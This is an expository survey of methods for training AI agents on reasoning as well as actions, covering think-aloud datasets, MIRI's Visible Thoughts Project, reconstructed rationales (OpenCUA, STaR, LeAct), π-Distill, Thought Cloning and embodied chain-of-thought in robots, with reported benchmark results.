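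Unusually, the team recruited novices as well as experts. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, while novices got tasks they did not know how to do and had to explore, make mistakes and search the web for help. An expert who has voided many invoices may not mention where the button is, but a novice will talk about looking for it. An agent in an unfamiliar program is in much the same position as the novice, so the novice's recordings may be more useful there, even though the novice's actions are worse.

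Two annotators reviewed each recording, and the team checked that the actions could be repeated. As with the game recordings, software transcribed the speech and a language model rewrote it as coherent reasoning. The team went on to vary the wording automatically and "enrich" the chains of reasoning. The dataset may therefore contain arguments that the annotators never made, and measuring the accuracy of the annotators' reports would require the original audio.

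For fine-tuning, the team instead had the agent go first. At each decision, the agent proposed actions, along with its reasoning, to an annotator working on a virtual machine. The annotator accepted a proposal or replaced it with a better thought and action, and the task continued from there. Unlike in an ordinary demonstration, the annotator showed the agent how to recover from its own mistakes. The team regularly replaced the agent with its newest version so that the corrections addressed its current weaknesses.

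When an annotator accepts reasoning proposed by the agent, the data records what the annotator approved, which may differ from what the annotator thought. If the agent proposes to void invoice 1180 "because it is the older of the two", a bookkeeper in a hurry may accept because the action is correct. The better reason, that invoice 1192 replaces it, is then never recorded. An agent that learned the worse reason would void older invoices that are still owed.

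### Asking at random moments

Thinking aloud all day is tiring, and the speaker chooses which moments to explain. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked occasional questions instead when collecting *OPeRA*, a dataset of online shopping. They recruited 84 frequent Amazon customers, who installed a browser extension and shopped as usual for four weeks. The extension saved clicks, scrolls and typing, along with the page each person was viewing. After certain kinds of action, it had an 8% chance of opening a small window that asked the shopper to explain what they had just done.

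This solves the problem of aligning reasoning with actions, since each answer belongs to a known action. It also samples the dull decisions, which a person thinking aloud might not mention. But the shopper always answers after acting, so the explanation may differ from what they were thinking beforehand.

The method also yields few reasons. In four weeks, 51 people contributed 28,904 actions and 604 reasons, about one for every 48 actions. Two-thirds of the actions were scrolls. After Wang and colleagues removed these and other uninformative actions, 5,856 actions and 207 reasons remained across 527 shopping sessions, so at least 320 sessions have no reasons.

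Recording real shopping has other limits. To protect participants, the extension did not record login, account or checkout pages, so the researchers had to infer purchases from clicks on buttons such as "buy now". No purchase is the correct one, so there is no verifier, and a model can only be tested on whether it predicts what the shopper did next.

Wang and colleagues gave four language models a shopper's history and asked for the next action. They then removed the shopper's profile from the input, and after that the earlier reasons as well. Taking out the reasons changed the accuracy of exact predictions very little:

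| Model | With earlier reasons | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22.1% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 8.3% | 8.8% |

Two models got slightly worse and two slightly better. With about 900 test actions, differences this small could easily be chance. GPT-4.1's score fell more on predicting whether a session would end in a purchase, from 58.5 to 51.2. The other three models' scores on this measure changed by less than one point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasons are valuable, but the evidence comes mostly from one model. The test was also weak because so few steps had a reason to remove. None of the models had trained on the data.

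*Customer-R1* (2025) describes a model trained partly on shoppers' recorded reasoning to write a reason before each predicted action. This training requires a reason for every action, but shoppers had explained only some of theirs, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the missing reasons from the page and the action, with real shoppers' answers as examples. In a dataset with 207 human reasons for 5,856 actions, Claude would write about 96% of the reasons.

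In an earlier use of think-aloud data, Wayve, a British self-driving company, had expert drivers comment on what they were doing as they drove around the UK. In 2023 it presented LINGO-1, a model trained on the images, driving data and commentary together. LINGO-1 described and explained driving but did not control the car, so it was not a test of whether training on commentary improves a model's driving.

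### The Visible Thoughts Project

The most ambitious attempt to have people write out their reasoning in full was the Visible Thoughts Project, announced in November 2021 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The project began as safety research. MIRI hypothesized that training language models to produce visible thoughts can make them easier to understand. Greater capability was a possible side effect.

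The task was a text adventure, in which a player types what a character does and a narrator, the dungeon master, describes what happens. MIRI wanted about 100 such stories, or runs, of about 1,000 steps each, with the dungeon master's thoughts written out at every step. The thoughts would average about 250 words a step, and the text the player sees about 50. They could be about the fictional world, the needs of the story, or facts to remember later. Writers could also record getting stuck and backing up, which a finished story never shows.

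In MIRI's published example, the player hears a shout at a school of magic. In the dungeon master's thoughts, the shout comes from Morven, an aggressive fire mage who has just met a zombie. The player's friend Lior recognizes the voice but doesn't know about the zombie, so he worries that Morven is about to start a fire. In the text the player sees, Lior says he hopes nobody is about to set the academy on fire. Without the thoughts, a reader could not tell whether this line was a joke or followed from what Lior knew.

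MIRI distinguished these thoughts from explanations because the thoughts were meant to help produce the text. The two writers of an early sample took turns, so the person who wrote a thought never wrote the text that followed from it. If the thought left out something important, the other writer noticed at once. This is a clever way to make the thoughts sufficient for the output, but the result is no longer a record of one person's thinking. The method does more for the trained model's faithfulness than for report accuracy.

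The training plan was close to the two-term loss for expert traces, with one mode of the model for the thoughts and another for the story. MIRI then wanted to test whether an untrained observer could read the thoughts and predict where the story was going, and whether editing a thought would change the story in a controllable way. Only the second tests faithfulness, since a model could pass the first with thoughts that accompany the story without affecting it.

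MIRI tried to produce the data privately in mid-2021 but found the work too slow. It then offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and $1 million for a further hundred. It estimated that one run would be about 300,000 words long and take a skilled author two months, and that 100 runs would total about 30 million words and 20 author-years.

By January 2022, MIRI had a partial run that met its standard. The run was 266 steps long, about a quarter of the planned length, and MIRI paid $5,320 for it. In March 2023, MIRI ended the $20,000 prizes for new runs and changed the rate to $10 a step. Under the later rules, before offering a contract, MIRI paid applicants $100 for a first sample of six to eight steps, gave them reviewers' comments, and paid $50 for five more steps. It stopped recruiting writers in October 2023.

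MIRI's *May 2024 newsletter* (2024) announced the end of the project. The institute had hoped to get a new kind of dataset and to find someone who could build an organization to produce it, but "neither hope played out." The field had also changed, and a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful two years later. ReAct, for example, appeared within a year of the project's launch.

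In its closing announcement, MIRI thanked "the many writers" but did not state how many runs they had finished, and it reported no results from a trained model. The project therefore provides evidence about how difficult such data is to collect, but it did not test its hypothesis.

### What the reasoning costs

MIRI's figures give a rough price for written reasoning. A run of 1,000 steps takes two author-months, or about 320 working hours, which is about 19 minutes a step. At the original $20 a step, a writer working at that speed would earn about $62 an hour, or just under 7 cents a word. At the later $10, the writer would earn about $31 an hour, or 3 cents a word. Those rates were for fiction, which many people can write. Tax accountants and surgeons would cost more per hour, and there are fewer of them.

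Speech is far cheaper per remark because the expert is doing the task anyway. At the same $31 an hour, a player who makes three remarks a minute costs about 17 cents per remark, including the recorded play. But each remark is only a sentence or so about the next move, rather than a page of planning. If only one remark in ten is specific enough to train on, each usable remark costs about $1.70, before transcription, alignment and filtering.

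The methods differ just as widely in how much reasoning they record. ByteDance's think-aloud recordings produced about two million spoken remarks in the roughly 11,000 hours estimated above. At the pace MIRI expected of its writers, the same hours would have produced about 34,000 steps of written thoughts. The occasional questions in the shopping study took participants almost no time but produced only 604 answers in four weeks. A developer who needs a reason at every step can rarely get all of them from people, which is why a language model wrote most of the reasons for *Customer-R1*.

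## Reconstructing the reasoning after the actions are recorded

Most datasets for training agents either contain no reasoning or contain reasoning that a language model wrote after the recording. *OpenCUA* (Wang et al.) compares its data with ten earlier collections of agent demonstrations, of which six have no reasoning and four have only short notes. One reason is that actions take little extra effort to record. A program can log the mouse and keyboard in the background while people do their ordinary work, and *PC Agent* (2024), which describes such a program, reports about 2,000 events per hour of computer use.

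In other cases the expert is an AI system whose owner hides its reasoning. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, note that the companies behind leading closed models commonly show the models' actions and at best a summary of their reasoning. A developer who watches such a model book a flight can therefore copy its actions but not its full reasoning.

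After the actions are recorded, a language model has to supply the reasons for them. Some developers check only that the added reasoning fits the action. Others measure whether it helps a model predict the action, or run the environment to see what a different action would have done.

### Asking a model to explain each action

In the simplest method, a language model is given the screen and the recorded action and writes the thought behind it. The PC Agent team did this in two steps with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A logged click is only a pair of coordinates, so GPT-4o first described what was at that position. In one case, (717, 387) was the search box at the top of a travel site. GPT-4o then wrote the thought, using the task description, the screenshot, the earlier actions with their thoughts, and the later actions.

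Seeing later actions makes it easier for a model to guess what a person was trying to do, but the model can then write thoughts that use information the person didn't have yet. At step 1 of the invoice task, the bookkeeper sees only an inbox. A model that has read ahead to step 3 might write "this one replaces 1180, so I'll have to void that" for step 1, even though nothing on the screen shows this yet.

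The team trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 133 recordings with thoughts reconstructed this way. Just over half of the recordings showed people making PowerPoint presentations to a brief. The team then asked the agent to make 20 posters about Turing Award winners, and 11 met the requirements. *PC Agent* treats the reconstructed thoughts as good approximations of human thinking, but the evaluation did not compare them with what the people had thought. The evaluation also did not include an agent trained on the same recordings without the thoughts.

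OpenCUA's method also checks the recorded steps and the generated reasoning for errors. It uses Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three roles, which Wang and colleagues call reflector, generator and summarizer. The reflector compares the screenshots before and after each action to find wrong or redundant steps. It explains what went wrong, and the developers exclude those steps from the training loss. The generator uses these reflections to write the reasoning for the next action, so if the bookkeeper opened the wrong message, that reasoning can begin with the mistake. The reflector also checks the generated reasoning against the screenshot and the recorded action. The summarizer rewrites vague task descriptions and scores each recording.

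This check would reject a thought about saving the form if it were paired with a click on "Void", but it would accept almost any sensible reason for voiding an invoice, whether or not it was the bookkeeper's actual reason.

Wang and colleagues tested several versions on OSWorld, the benchmark of desktop tasks:

| What varied | Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in the training data | Short | 11.5% |
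| | Long, with reflection on errors | 15.3% |
| Format of the training examples | Thought and action | 13.1% |
| | Mixture of the three formats below | 18.5% |
| What the trained agent writes in use | Action only | 16.9% |
| | Thought, then action | 18.5% |
| | Description of the screen, thought, then action | 17.6% |

Training on about 27,000 trajectories with no reasoning gave only 4.4%. The full recipe reached 18.5% with about as many trajectories, but it also changed how the history was presented to the model and mixed in other kinds of data, so not all of the 14-point gain can be attributed to the reasoning. The comparison of short and long reasoning is better evidence of what reasoning adds. Replacing short explanations with longer, better ones for the same recordings added 3.8 points, which Wang and colleagues attribute to better correction of errors.

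The agent's score fell by only 1.6 points, or about six of the benchmark's 369 tasks, when it acted without writing thoughts after training. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on thoughts rather than from writing one before each click.

### Keeping only the reasons that lead back to the action

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) introduced a test of reasoning that does not require anyone to judge the text. A model writes out its reasoning and then answers a question, and the reasoning stays in the data only if the answer is correct.

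When the model gets a question wrong, the developers give it the correct answer and have it write reasoning to support that answer. They fine-tune the model on this reasoning and on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeat the process with the improved model. With an action log, the recorded action takes the place of the correct answer, as in the Game-TARS filter on players' thoughts.

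The method in *STaR* works only if the model already does better than chance. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could not begin to improve this way even on arithmetic. The method also works badly when guesses are often right, as they would be for a support agent that can only approve or refuse a refund, because poor reasoning that happens to reach the right answer is kept as training data. *STaR* leaves open how to remove it.

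A model will rarely click the right button by luck in software with hundreds of buttons, but the right click is obvious at many steps. Once the invoice form is complete, the model will probably click "Save" whatever reason it has just written, so every reason passes. To tell whether a reason helped, a developer also has to know what the model would have done without it.

### Scoring how much a reason helps

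Yang, Shi and colleagues, in *LeAct*, make that comparison. Working at Princeton, they wanted to learn from experts that never put anything into words, such as programs that solve poker games. They treat the expert's missing reasoning as a latent, or unobserved, variable that connects the situation to the action. With s for the situation, r for the reasoning and a for the action, the probability that a model takes the expert's action is a sum over all the reasoning it might write first:

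p(a | s) = Σᵣ p(r | s) · p(a | s, r)

Training should make this probability larger, but nobody can add up every possible text. Yang and colleagues instead show the model the expert's action, have it write a few candidate explanations, and estimate how much each one matters to the sum. Let q(r | s, a) be the probability that the model writes r with the action in view. The proper weight for a candidate is then

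p(r, a | s) / q(r | s, a) = e^Δ · ρ · p(a | s)

where

Δ = log p(a | s, r) − log p(a | s)

ρ = p(r | s) / q(r | s, a)

The factor p(a | s) is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking. Δ is positive if the reasoning makes the expert's action more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. ρ is small for text that the model would rarely write without seeing the answer.

Yang and colleagues rank candidates by Δ alone because ρ is difficult to compute, so the score does not penalize an explanation that gives the answer away. To make such explanations less likely in the poker games, they show the model only a rough description of the expert's play, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and tell it to leave out numbers.

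Their worked example comes from Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game in which each player has one private card and the players share one face-up card. The player holds a king and the shared card is also a king, which makes a very strong pair. The expert program raises 70% of the time, calls 30% of the time and never folds. The model wrote three explanations:

| Explanation begins | Δ | Probability of the expert's play |
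|---|---|---|
| "fold, board scary…" | −0.05 | about 5% lower |
| "call is top, raise for value…" | +0.18 | about 20% higher |
| "call, control pot size…" | +0.04 | about 4% higher |

The method discards the advice to fold and keeps the other two. (When the expert mixes its actions, as here, Δ is an average over the mixture.)

A full round of training has four steps:

1. For each situation, the model sees the outline of the expert's action and writes eight explanations.
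2. After each explanation, the model states its own odds for every action, and the program computes Δ. The baseline, p(a | s), comes from four attempts in which the model reasons without seeing the expert's action. An explanation therefore has to beat the model's own thinking.
3. The program keeps the two explanations with the highest scores, provided that the scores are positive.
4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write the kept reasoning from the situation alone and then to give the expert's odds. It also teaches the model to write such reasoning when it is shown the action, which improves the candidates in the next round.

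The researchers ran up to three rounds. The standard rises each round because explanations that only match what the model can now work out itself no longer score above zero.

### How LeAct compared with plain imitation

The student in every experiment was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues compared LeAct with behavior cloning, which trains on the expert's odds with no reasoning, and with expert iteration. In expert iteration, the model makes eight attempts at reasoning without seeing the expert's action, and the program keeps the two that come closest to that action. Both LeAct and expert iteration started from a model already fine-tuned on reasoning written by larger commercial models, so LeAct did not learn to reason about these games from actions alone.

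The table gives exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could win against the trained model. Perfect play scores zero.

| Game | Situations | Behavior cloning | Expert iteration | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, small | 4,032 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Leduc, medium | 47,040 | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Leduc, large | 79,872 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |
| Liar's Dice | 24,576 | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |
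| Leduc, three players | 13,878 | 0.773 | 0.473 | 0.005 |

(The last row uses a related measure for more than two players.)

Plain imitation did best on the small game. On the medium game it did about as well as LeAct, with a gap smaller than the variation between repeated tests. Yang and colleagues attribute this to memorization, since a model of this size can store the expert's answer for every situation in a small game. That can't be the whole explanation, because plain imitation failed on the three-player game, which has fewer situations than the medium one.

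Memorized answers did not carry over to new cards. In another test on the medium game, the researchers trained models on hands of twos, fours, sixes, eights and tens, then tested them on threes, fives, sevens, nines and jacks. The models' divergence from the expert's odds, where zero is an exact match, was 2.11 for plain imitation, 2.07 for expert iteration and 0.72 for LeAct. In Flop Hold'em, the models trained on some 80,000 of about a billion possible situations, and LeAct beat plain imitation by about six big blinds (the game's standard forced bet) per hundred hands.

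The results on a simulated robot that stacks cubes are harder to interpret. On tasks with successful demonstrations, the starting model placed 54% of the cubes correctly in a single attempt, and LeAct lowered this to 35%. When only the best of 64 attempts at each task was counted, LeAct raised the share from 82% to 89%. Training had made the attempts more varied, which helps only if something, such as a verifier in a training environment, can pick out the good ones. *LeAct* also reports best-of-eight scores for poker, but these are selected using the expert's answer, which a player would not have during a game.

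To test whether the gain came from the score, Yang and colleagues repeated the training on the medium game, keeping a random explanation for each situation instead of the one with the highest Δ. LeAct's advantage disappeared, although the explanations came from the same pool and the amount of data was the same.

The score was not enough by itself, however. When they trained on the selected reasoning but used the model's own action as the target instead of the expert's odds, exploitability rose from 0.16 to 1.06, compared with 0.44 for expert iteration with its usual target. In that version of LeAct, 94% of the explanations repeated the expert's odds word for word, despite the precautions. In the standard version, 15% to 21% of candidates contained one of the exact figures, and these scored lower on average than the rest.

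### A reason that helps need not be the expert's

LeAct's poker programs found their strategies by playing the game repeatedly and adjusting the choices that had lost the most, so they had no reasons that anyone could put into words. The explanations for their moves are therefore new, and a high score does not guarantee that they are sound.

In one high-scoring example, the player holds a seven, the shared card is a three, and the opponent has bet. The expert folds 62% of the time and calls 38% of the time. According to the model's explanation, about 60% of the opponent's possible cards beat a seven, a call needs a 33% chance of winning, and the player has a 40% chance, so the player should mostly fold. In fact, exactly half of the unseen cards (19 of 38) beat the seven, and a 40% chance of winning favors calling when 33% is enough. But the explanation moved the model's prediction from a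 third for each action to 58% fold and 40% call, very close to the expert, and Δ measures only that movement.

The refund log shows why this limits every method that works from the actions alone. Each refund went to a new customer for an order under $50. Suppose a model gives a refund a probability of 0.6 before reading any reason, and 0.95 after reading either "the order is small" or "the customer is new". Both reasons then score

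Δ = log(0.95 / 0.6) ≈ 0.46

on every row of the log. The filter keeps both, or whichever one the model happened to write. A model that knows how shops usually work may well guess the right rule, but the guess comes from its general knowledge and adds no evidence about this particular shop. A support worker's recorded reason can be wrong too, but it at least comes from someone who took part in the decision.

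### Trying the actions that the expert did not take

A training environment can provide evidence that the log lacks. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) have the agent propose several alternatives to the expert's action in each situation of a demonstration, then carry them out to see what happens. On a flight-booking site, the agent might enter an invalid date and get an error message. The method needs no verifier because the agent learns from the resulting screens rather than from a reward.

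In the invoice example, the agent might enter 1192 without voiding 1180. The supplier's account would then show $833 owing instead of $412. A model given both results can explain that voiding 1180 avoids owing both amounts, and anyone can check the explanation by rerunning both actions.

Zhang and colleagues use these trials in two ways. In *self-reflection*, the model compares the expert's action with the alternatives, explains why the expert's was better, and trains on the explanation followed by the expert's action. In *implicit world modeling*, it writes no explanation. It first learns to predict what each action will lead to, by minimizing

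L = −Σ log p(next state | state, action)

and then imitates the expert in the ordinary way.

Both methods beat plain imitation across eight environments, which included websites, tool use and long-range planning. They matched or exceeded it with half the expert data or less, and they gave reinforcement learning a better starting point where a reward was available. World modeling helped without any written reasons, so some of the benefit probably comes from learning what actions do.

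The trials show only the immediate result, so they won't show the harm from leaving 1180 open if it appears at the next payment run, two weeks later. The agent also proposes the alternatives itself. The support worker would have preferred to send a replacement mug, but that option enters the explanation only if the agent happens to propose it.

### Putting an expert program's calculation into words

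Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, can output both its chosen move and the line of play it calculates as best for both sides. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, gave this line to Google's Gemini 3 Flash for tens of thousands of chess puzzles and had it write four to ten sentences of analysis for each. Gemini wrote the analysis, but the moves it discusses come from Stockfish's search, so part of the analysis describes what the expert actually computed.

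Gemini also received each puzzle's difficulty rating and tactical theme, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others. Tang and colleagues prompted it to reason as though the solution were unknown while working toward the engine's line, a method they call *feigned discovery*. They wanted the student to learn how to find a move, and worried that if Gemini openly started from the answer, it would only justify it. The student receives the position and the legal moves, but none of the hints.

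The student, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, could initially solve almost none of the puzzles. It solved 40.9% of the 900 test puzzles after fine-tuning on about 39,000 explanations, and 48.1% after reinforcement learning. Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the explanations, solved 40.8% unaided. The student could surpass it because the solutions in the explanations came from Stockfish. These figures do not isolate the value of the explanations, because none comes from a student trained on the moves alone.

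Smaller runs with 8,000 examples show which parts of the prompt mattered:

| What Gemini received | Puzzles the student solved |
|---|---|
| Best line, hints, told to feign discovery | 20.1% |
| Several candidate lines instead of one | 17.6% |
| No tactical theme | 17.3% |
| Not told to feign discovery | 16.3% |

An engine evaluates many lines before choosing one, so an explanation based on several lines should be closer to what it calculated, but the student learned less from those explanations. Of the parts of the prompt that the team tried removing, the pretense of not knowing the answer helped most, even though it misrepresents how the text was produced. Both results go against the idea that a more accurate account of the expert's reasoning makes better training data.

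On the hardest puzzles, reinforcement learning lowered the student's accuracy from 26% to 22%, a difference of four puzzles in a hundred that may be due to chance. Tang and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning often fails to capture the logic of difficult positions, which would leave reinforcement learning with little to build on.

### Learning from the actions without explaining them

Penaloza and colleagues do without the explanations. Their method, π-Distill, uses the expert's actions as privileged information, meaning something the model can see in training but not in use. One model plays two roles. As the teacher, it has a list of the expert's actions in its prompt. As the student, it has only the task. The teacher attempts the task, writing its own reasoning as it goes, and the environment rewards the result. Training then increases

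J = α · J_teacher + (1 − α) · J_student

J_teacher is higher when the teacher succeeds, and J_student is higher when the student, without the list, becomes more likely to produce what the successful teacher wrote and did. Both terms include a penalty for differences between teacher and student, which discourages the teacher from succeeding in ways the student could never reproduce. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Because the two roles share all their parameters, training one also changes the other.

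For the invoice, the teacher's prompt might list "open message, void 1180, create 1192". The teacher still has to write the reasoning that connects each action to the next, but the list makes it more likely that this reasoning ends with the accounts in order. Some of the reasoning may be useless to the student, such as "the hint tells me to void 1180". The researchers penalized words like "hint", but this made little difference to the final scores.

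To compare π-Distill with training on full reasoning, they needed an expert whose reasoning was open, and chose DeepSeek V3.1. The tasks were planning trips and handling customer requests for an online shop:

| Training method | Travel, 4B model | Shop, 4B model | Travel, 8B model | Shop, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on actions, then reinforcement learning | 23.3% | 17.6% | 31.3% | 23.5% |
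| Fine-tuning on actions and full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 26.4% | 23.3% | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| π-Distill with α = 0.5 | 33.8% | 22.6% | 41.1% | 30.6% |

Including the expert's reasoning added between 1 and 6 points in the standard recipe. π-Distill, which does not use that reasoning, scored 7 to 9 points higher on travel tasks than the standard recipe with full reasoning, though its own travel scores varied by about 7 points between runs. The two scored about the same on the shop tasks. These results reflect the difference in training methods more than the value of reasoning, because in π-Distill the model practices the tasks with access to the expert's actions, while in the standard recipe it first learns to copy the expert and then practices without help.

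Training on the expert's full reasoning still had an advantage with weaker models. On seven sets of search questions unlike anything in training, the 4-billion-parameter model did best after training on the expert's reasoning, while the 8-billion-parameter model did best with π-Distill. A third model, based on Llama, completed no tasks, even with the expert's actions in its prompt, so the teacher had no successes to learn from. Penaloza and colleagues had to fine-tune it on DeepSeek's full reasoning before π-Distill could begin. They could not have done this with an expert whose reasoning was hidden.

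## Measured gains from training on reasoning as well as actions

The direct way to measure what reasoning adds is to train two agents on the same demonstrations, with the reasoning removed for one of them. Few researchers have done exactly that. In most similar experiments, the agent trained on reasoning also had a larger network, facts supplied by other AI models, or extra practice on the tested task, which may explain some of its lead.

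### Thought Cloning

Hu and Clune ran their experiments in BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms containing colored keys, balls, boxes and doors. The agent gets a mission such as "put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key". It sees only the 49 squares in front of it, and walls and closed doors block its view, so a mission can take hundreds of steps.

Their model has two parts. The thought generator reads the mission, the observations and the agent's earlier thoughts, then writes a short thought such as "open red door to explore". The action generator reads the mission, the observations and the current thought, then chooses a move. For comparison, Hu and Clune trained the action generator alone by behavior cloning, without thoughts. They also trained several variants to check whether network size or the amount of data explained the difference. The table shows average success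 over five training runs, on room layouts not in the training data.

| Agent | Parameters | Demonstrations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought Cloning | 82.5 million | 1 million, with thoughts | 96.2% |
| Behavior cloning | 20.6 million | 1 million | 91.2% |
| Behavior cloning, more data | 20.6 million | 2 million | 91.4% |
| Behavior cloning, larger network | 83.9 million | 1 million | 91.9% |
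| Behavior cloning, larger network and more data | 83.9 million | 2 million | 92.7% |
| Two-part network, no thoughts to imitate | 82.5 million | 1 million | 65.5% |

Training on the thoughts cut the failure rate from 8.8% to 3.8%. A second million demonstrations without thoughts cut it by only 0.2 points, so plain imitation had little to gain from more of the same data. In the last row, the first part of the network passed raw numbers to the second part instead of words, and nothing in the data indicated what those numbers should mean. Without the thoughts, the two-part network did not help: this agent did far worse than plain behavior cloning, and its results varied widely between runs.

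The agent trained on thoughts also learned faster. It was ahead at every quarter of training, and plain behavior cloning took orders of magnitude longer to reach the level Thought Cloning reached early on. But the speed comparison is less reliable than the comparison of final scores, because Hu and Clune set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, ten times higher for Thought Cloning.

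Thought Cloning's lead over behavior cloning grew as the missions got further from the training data, in length or in number of parts. Training missions took 84 steps on average, while the longest test missions took more than 425, a length with less than a 6-in-100,000 chance of appearing in training. Thought Cloning also adapted better when both agents were trained further on the hard missions. In another test, Hu and Clune gave the trained Thought Cloning agent correct thoughts instead of letting it write its own, and it solved nearly all of even the hardest missions. Most of its failures therefore came from choosing the wrong plan rather than from carrying out a good plan badly.

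Those correct thoughts, like all the thoughts in the training data, came from a program. BabyAI includes a hand-coded solver that keeps a list of subgoals, and Hu and Clune used fixed rules to turn its internal state into sentences. This guaranteed that every step had a thought and that the thought named the subgoal that actually produced the move. The thoughts also recorded purposes that the moves alone don't reveal, such as whether the solver opened a red door to complete the mission or just to see what was behind it.

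Human reasons have more gaps and are sometimes wrong. To make the data more realistic, Hu and Clune gave each step a 1% chance of being followed by a random thought and one to six random moves. This noise resembles a video commentator wandering off the subject. The experiment does not show how much damage it would do if a person made the right move and then gave a plausible but false reason for it, because the noise did not simulate that kind of error.

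### Explanations that decide which rule an agent learns

An earlier experiment gives some idea of what a false reason could do. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning, so there were no expert actions to hold fixed. They kept the task and the reward the same and varied the explanations. The agent enters a room with four objects and earns a reward for choosing the odd one out, such as the only green object or the only large one.

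During training, the environment generated short sentences describing the object in front of the agent and explaining which features made its choice right or wrong. The agent had to predict these sentences as a side task, but it did not read them before choosing and received none when tested. Agents trained this way solved the task more than 90% of the time. Agents trained without explanations partly learned a simple two-dimensional version and stayed near chance in a three-dimensional one.

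Lampinen and colleagues then built a task with the same ambiguity as the refund log. In training, the correct object was unique in color, shape and texture, so an agent could earn the full reward by choosing on any one of them. At test, one object was unique in color, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by color, the easiest feature to learn. Agents trained with explanations that mentioned only one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, whichever of the three it was. The effect was large, though there were only three training runs per condition.

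The agents earned no extra reward for using the feature that the explanations named. They adopted it because the explanations named it, and a false explanation would presumably have the same effect. Support staff who misstate why they approve refunds could therefore teach an agent the wrong rule, even if every refund in the log is correct.

The explanations also had to be about what the agent was doing. Sentences about the current room that were unrelated to the agent's behavior helped much less, and sentences drawn at random from other rooms did not help at all. Giving the agent the explanations as input, instead of having it predict them, did not help either. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that an agent can easily ignore explanations it receives as input but has to learn something to predict them.

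In the hardest version, the agent could change one property of an object in each of three practice trials to find out which feature mattered. A fourth trial offered ten times the reward. Only agents trained with explanations learned to run these experiments. However, the explanations they were trained on were always true and came from a program that knew the answer. The agents also began with no knowledge of language and needed to see many similar sentences, so the amount of explanation they required is a poor guide to what a pretrained language model would need.

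### Robots that describe the scene before they move

A robot arm's policy takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the mushroom in the pot", and outputs a small movement. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model in several ways on the same 60,000 demonstrations, recorded by people steering the arm remotely. One version learned only the movements, while the full version first wrote a plan, the current subtask, the direction to move and why, the position of the gripper and the location of each object in view.

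Software produced all of this text, not the people steering the arm. Object detectors located the items, and a program worked out the direction from the arm's recorded movement over the next four steps. Google's Gemini 1.0 then wrote the plan and the short explanations. Labeling the 2.5 million steps took seven days.

| Text before each movement | Success, familiar camera view | Success, new camera view |
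|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 30% |
| Plan and subtasks only | 48% | 48% |
| Full description | 66% | 64% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gains from the full description are well beyond what chance would explain. On the familiar view, the plan alone added only 4 points. The plan is the part most like an expert's spoken reasoning, such as a bookkeeper's remark that "if both stay open we'll pay twice." Much of the rest gives the locations of objects, which is a different kind of information.

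The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the knowledge held by the models that wrote it. The detectors and Gemini were trained on far more images and text than the robot demonstrations contain, and their labels passed on some of that knowledge. On the task "put the edible object in the bowl", for example, success with the familiar view rose from 25% to 88%.

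### Better training or more computation in use

Zawalski and colleagues' result has at least two possible explanations. Learning to write the descriptions may teach a model to detect the right features of a scene. Or writing several hundred tokens before each movement may help simply because the model does more computation before it acts. If the first explanation is right, developers can skip the writing after training and avoid the delay.

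In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) separated these effects by training variants of a 1-billion-parameter model on 90 simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each. They repeated the most promising variants on a real robot arm.

| Training | Writes reasoning in use | Simulated tasks | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
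| Reasoning before each action | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Reasoning before some actions, absent before others | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning alone first, then actions alone | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning and actions as separate examples, mixed together | No | 69.3% | – |
| Reasoning shown as context, without learning to write it | No | 70.3% | – |
| Meaningless tokens before each action | Meaningless tokens | 63.4–63.9% | – |

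The meaningless tokens, which gave the model the same extra computation without the content, lowered its score. On the simulated tasks, a model that had learned to write reasoning did just as well when it acted without writing any, so almost the whole gain came from training. Learning to write the reasoning mattered more than seeing it, since the model given the reasoning as context but not trained to produce it gained only 3 of the 9 points. Lampinen and colleagues' agents showed the same pattern, and OpenCUA's desktop agent also lost little when it acted without writing thoughts.

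On the real arm, leaving out the reasoning lowered the success rate by 17 points. Chen and colleagues suspect that 90 simulated tasks are few enough for a model to learn the descriptions completely, while a real table has objects it has never seen. When told to reach for ketchup, a wrench or a mallet, the arm succeeded 67% of the time with written reasoning and 22% without. Most failures involved the wrong object or a collision, which the written object locations and movement directions should help prevent.

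Training on the reasoning first and the actions afterwards kept 19 of the 27 points gained on the real arm. Each variant had about 110 trials, so it is uncertain whether this one falls between the other two. If the result holds, a developer could train first on experts' commentary and then on a separate action log, because this method doesn't need reasoning and actions from the same recording. Chen and colleagues did not test commentary from a separate source.

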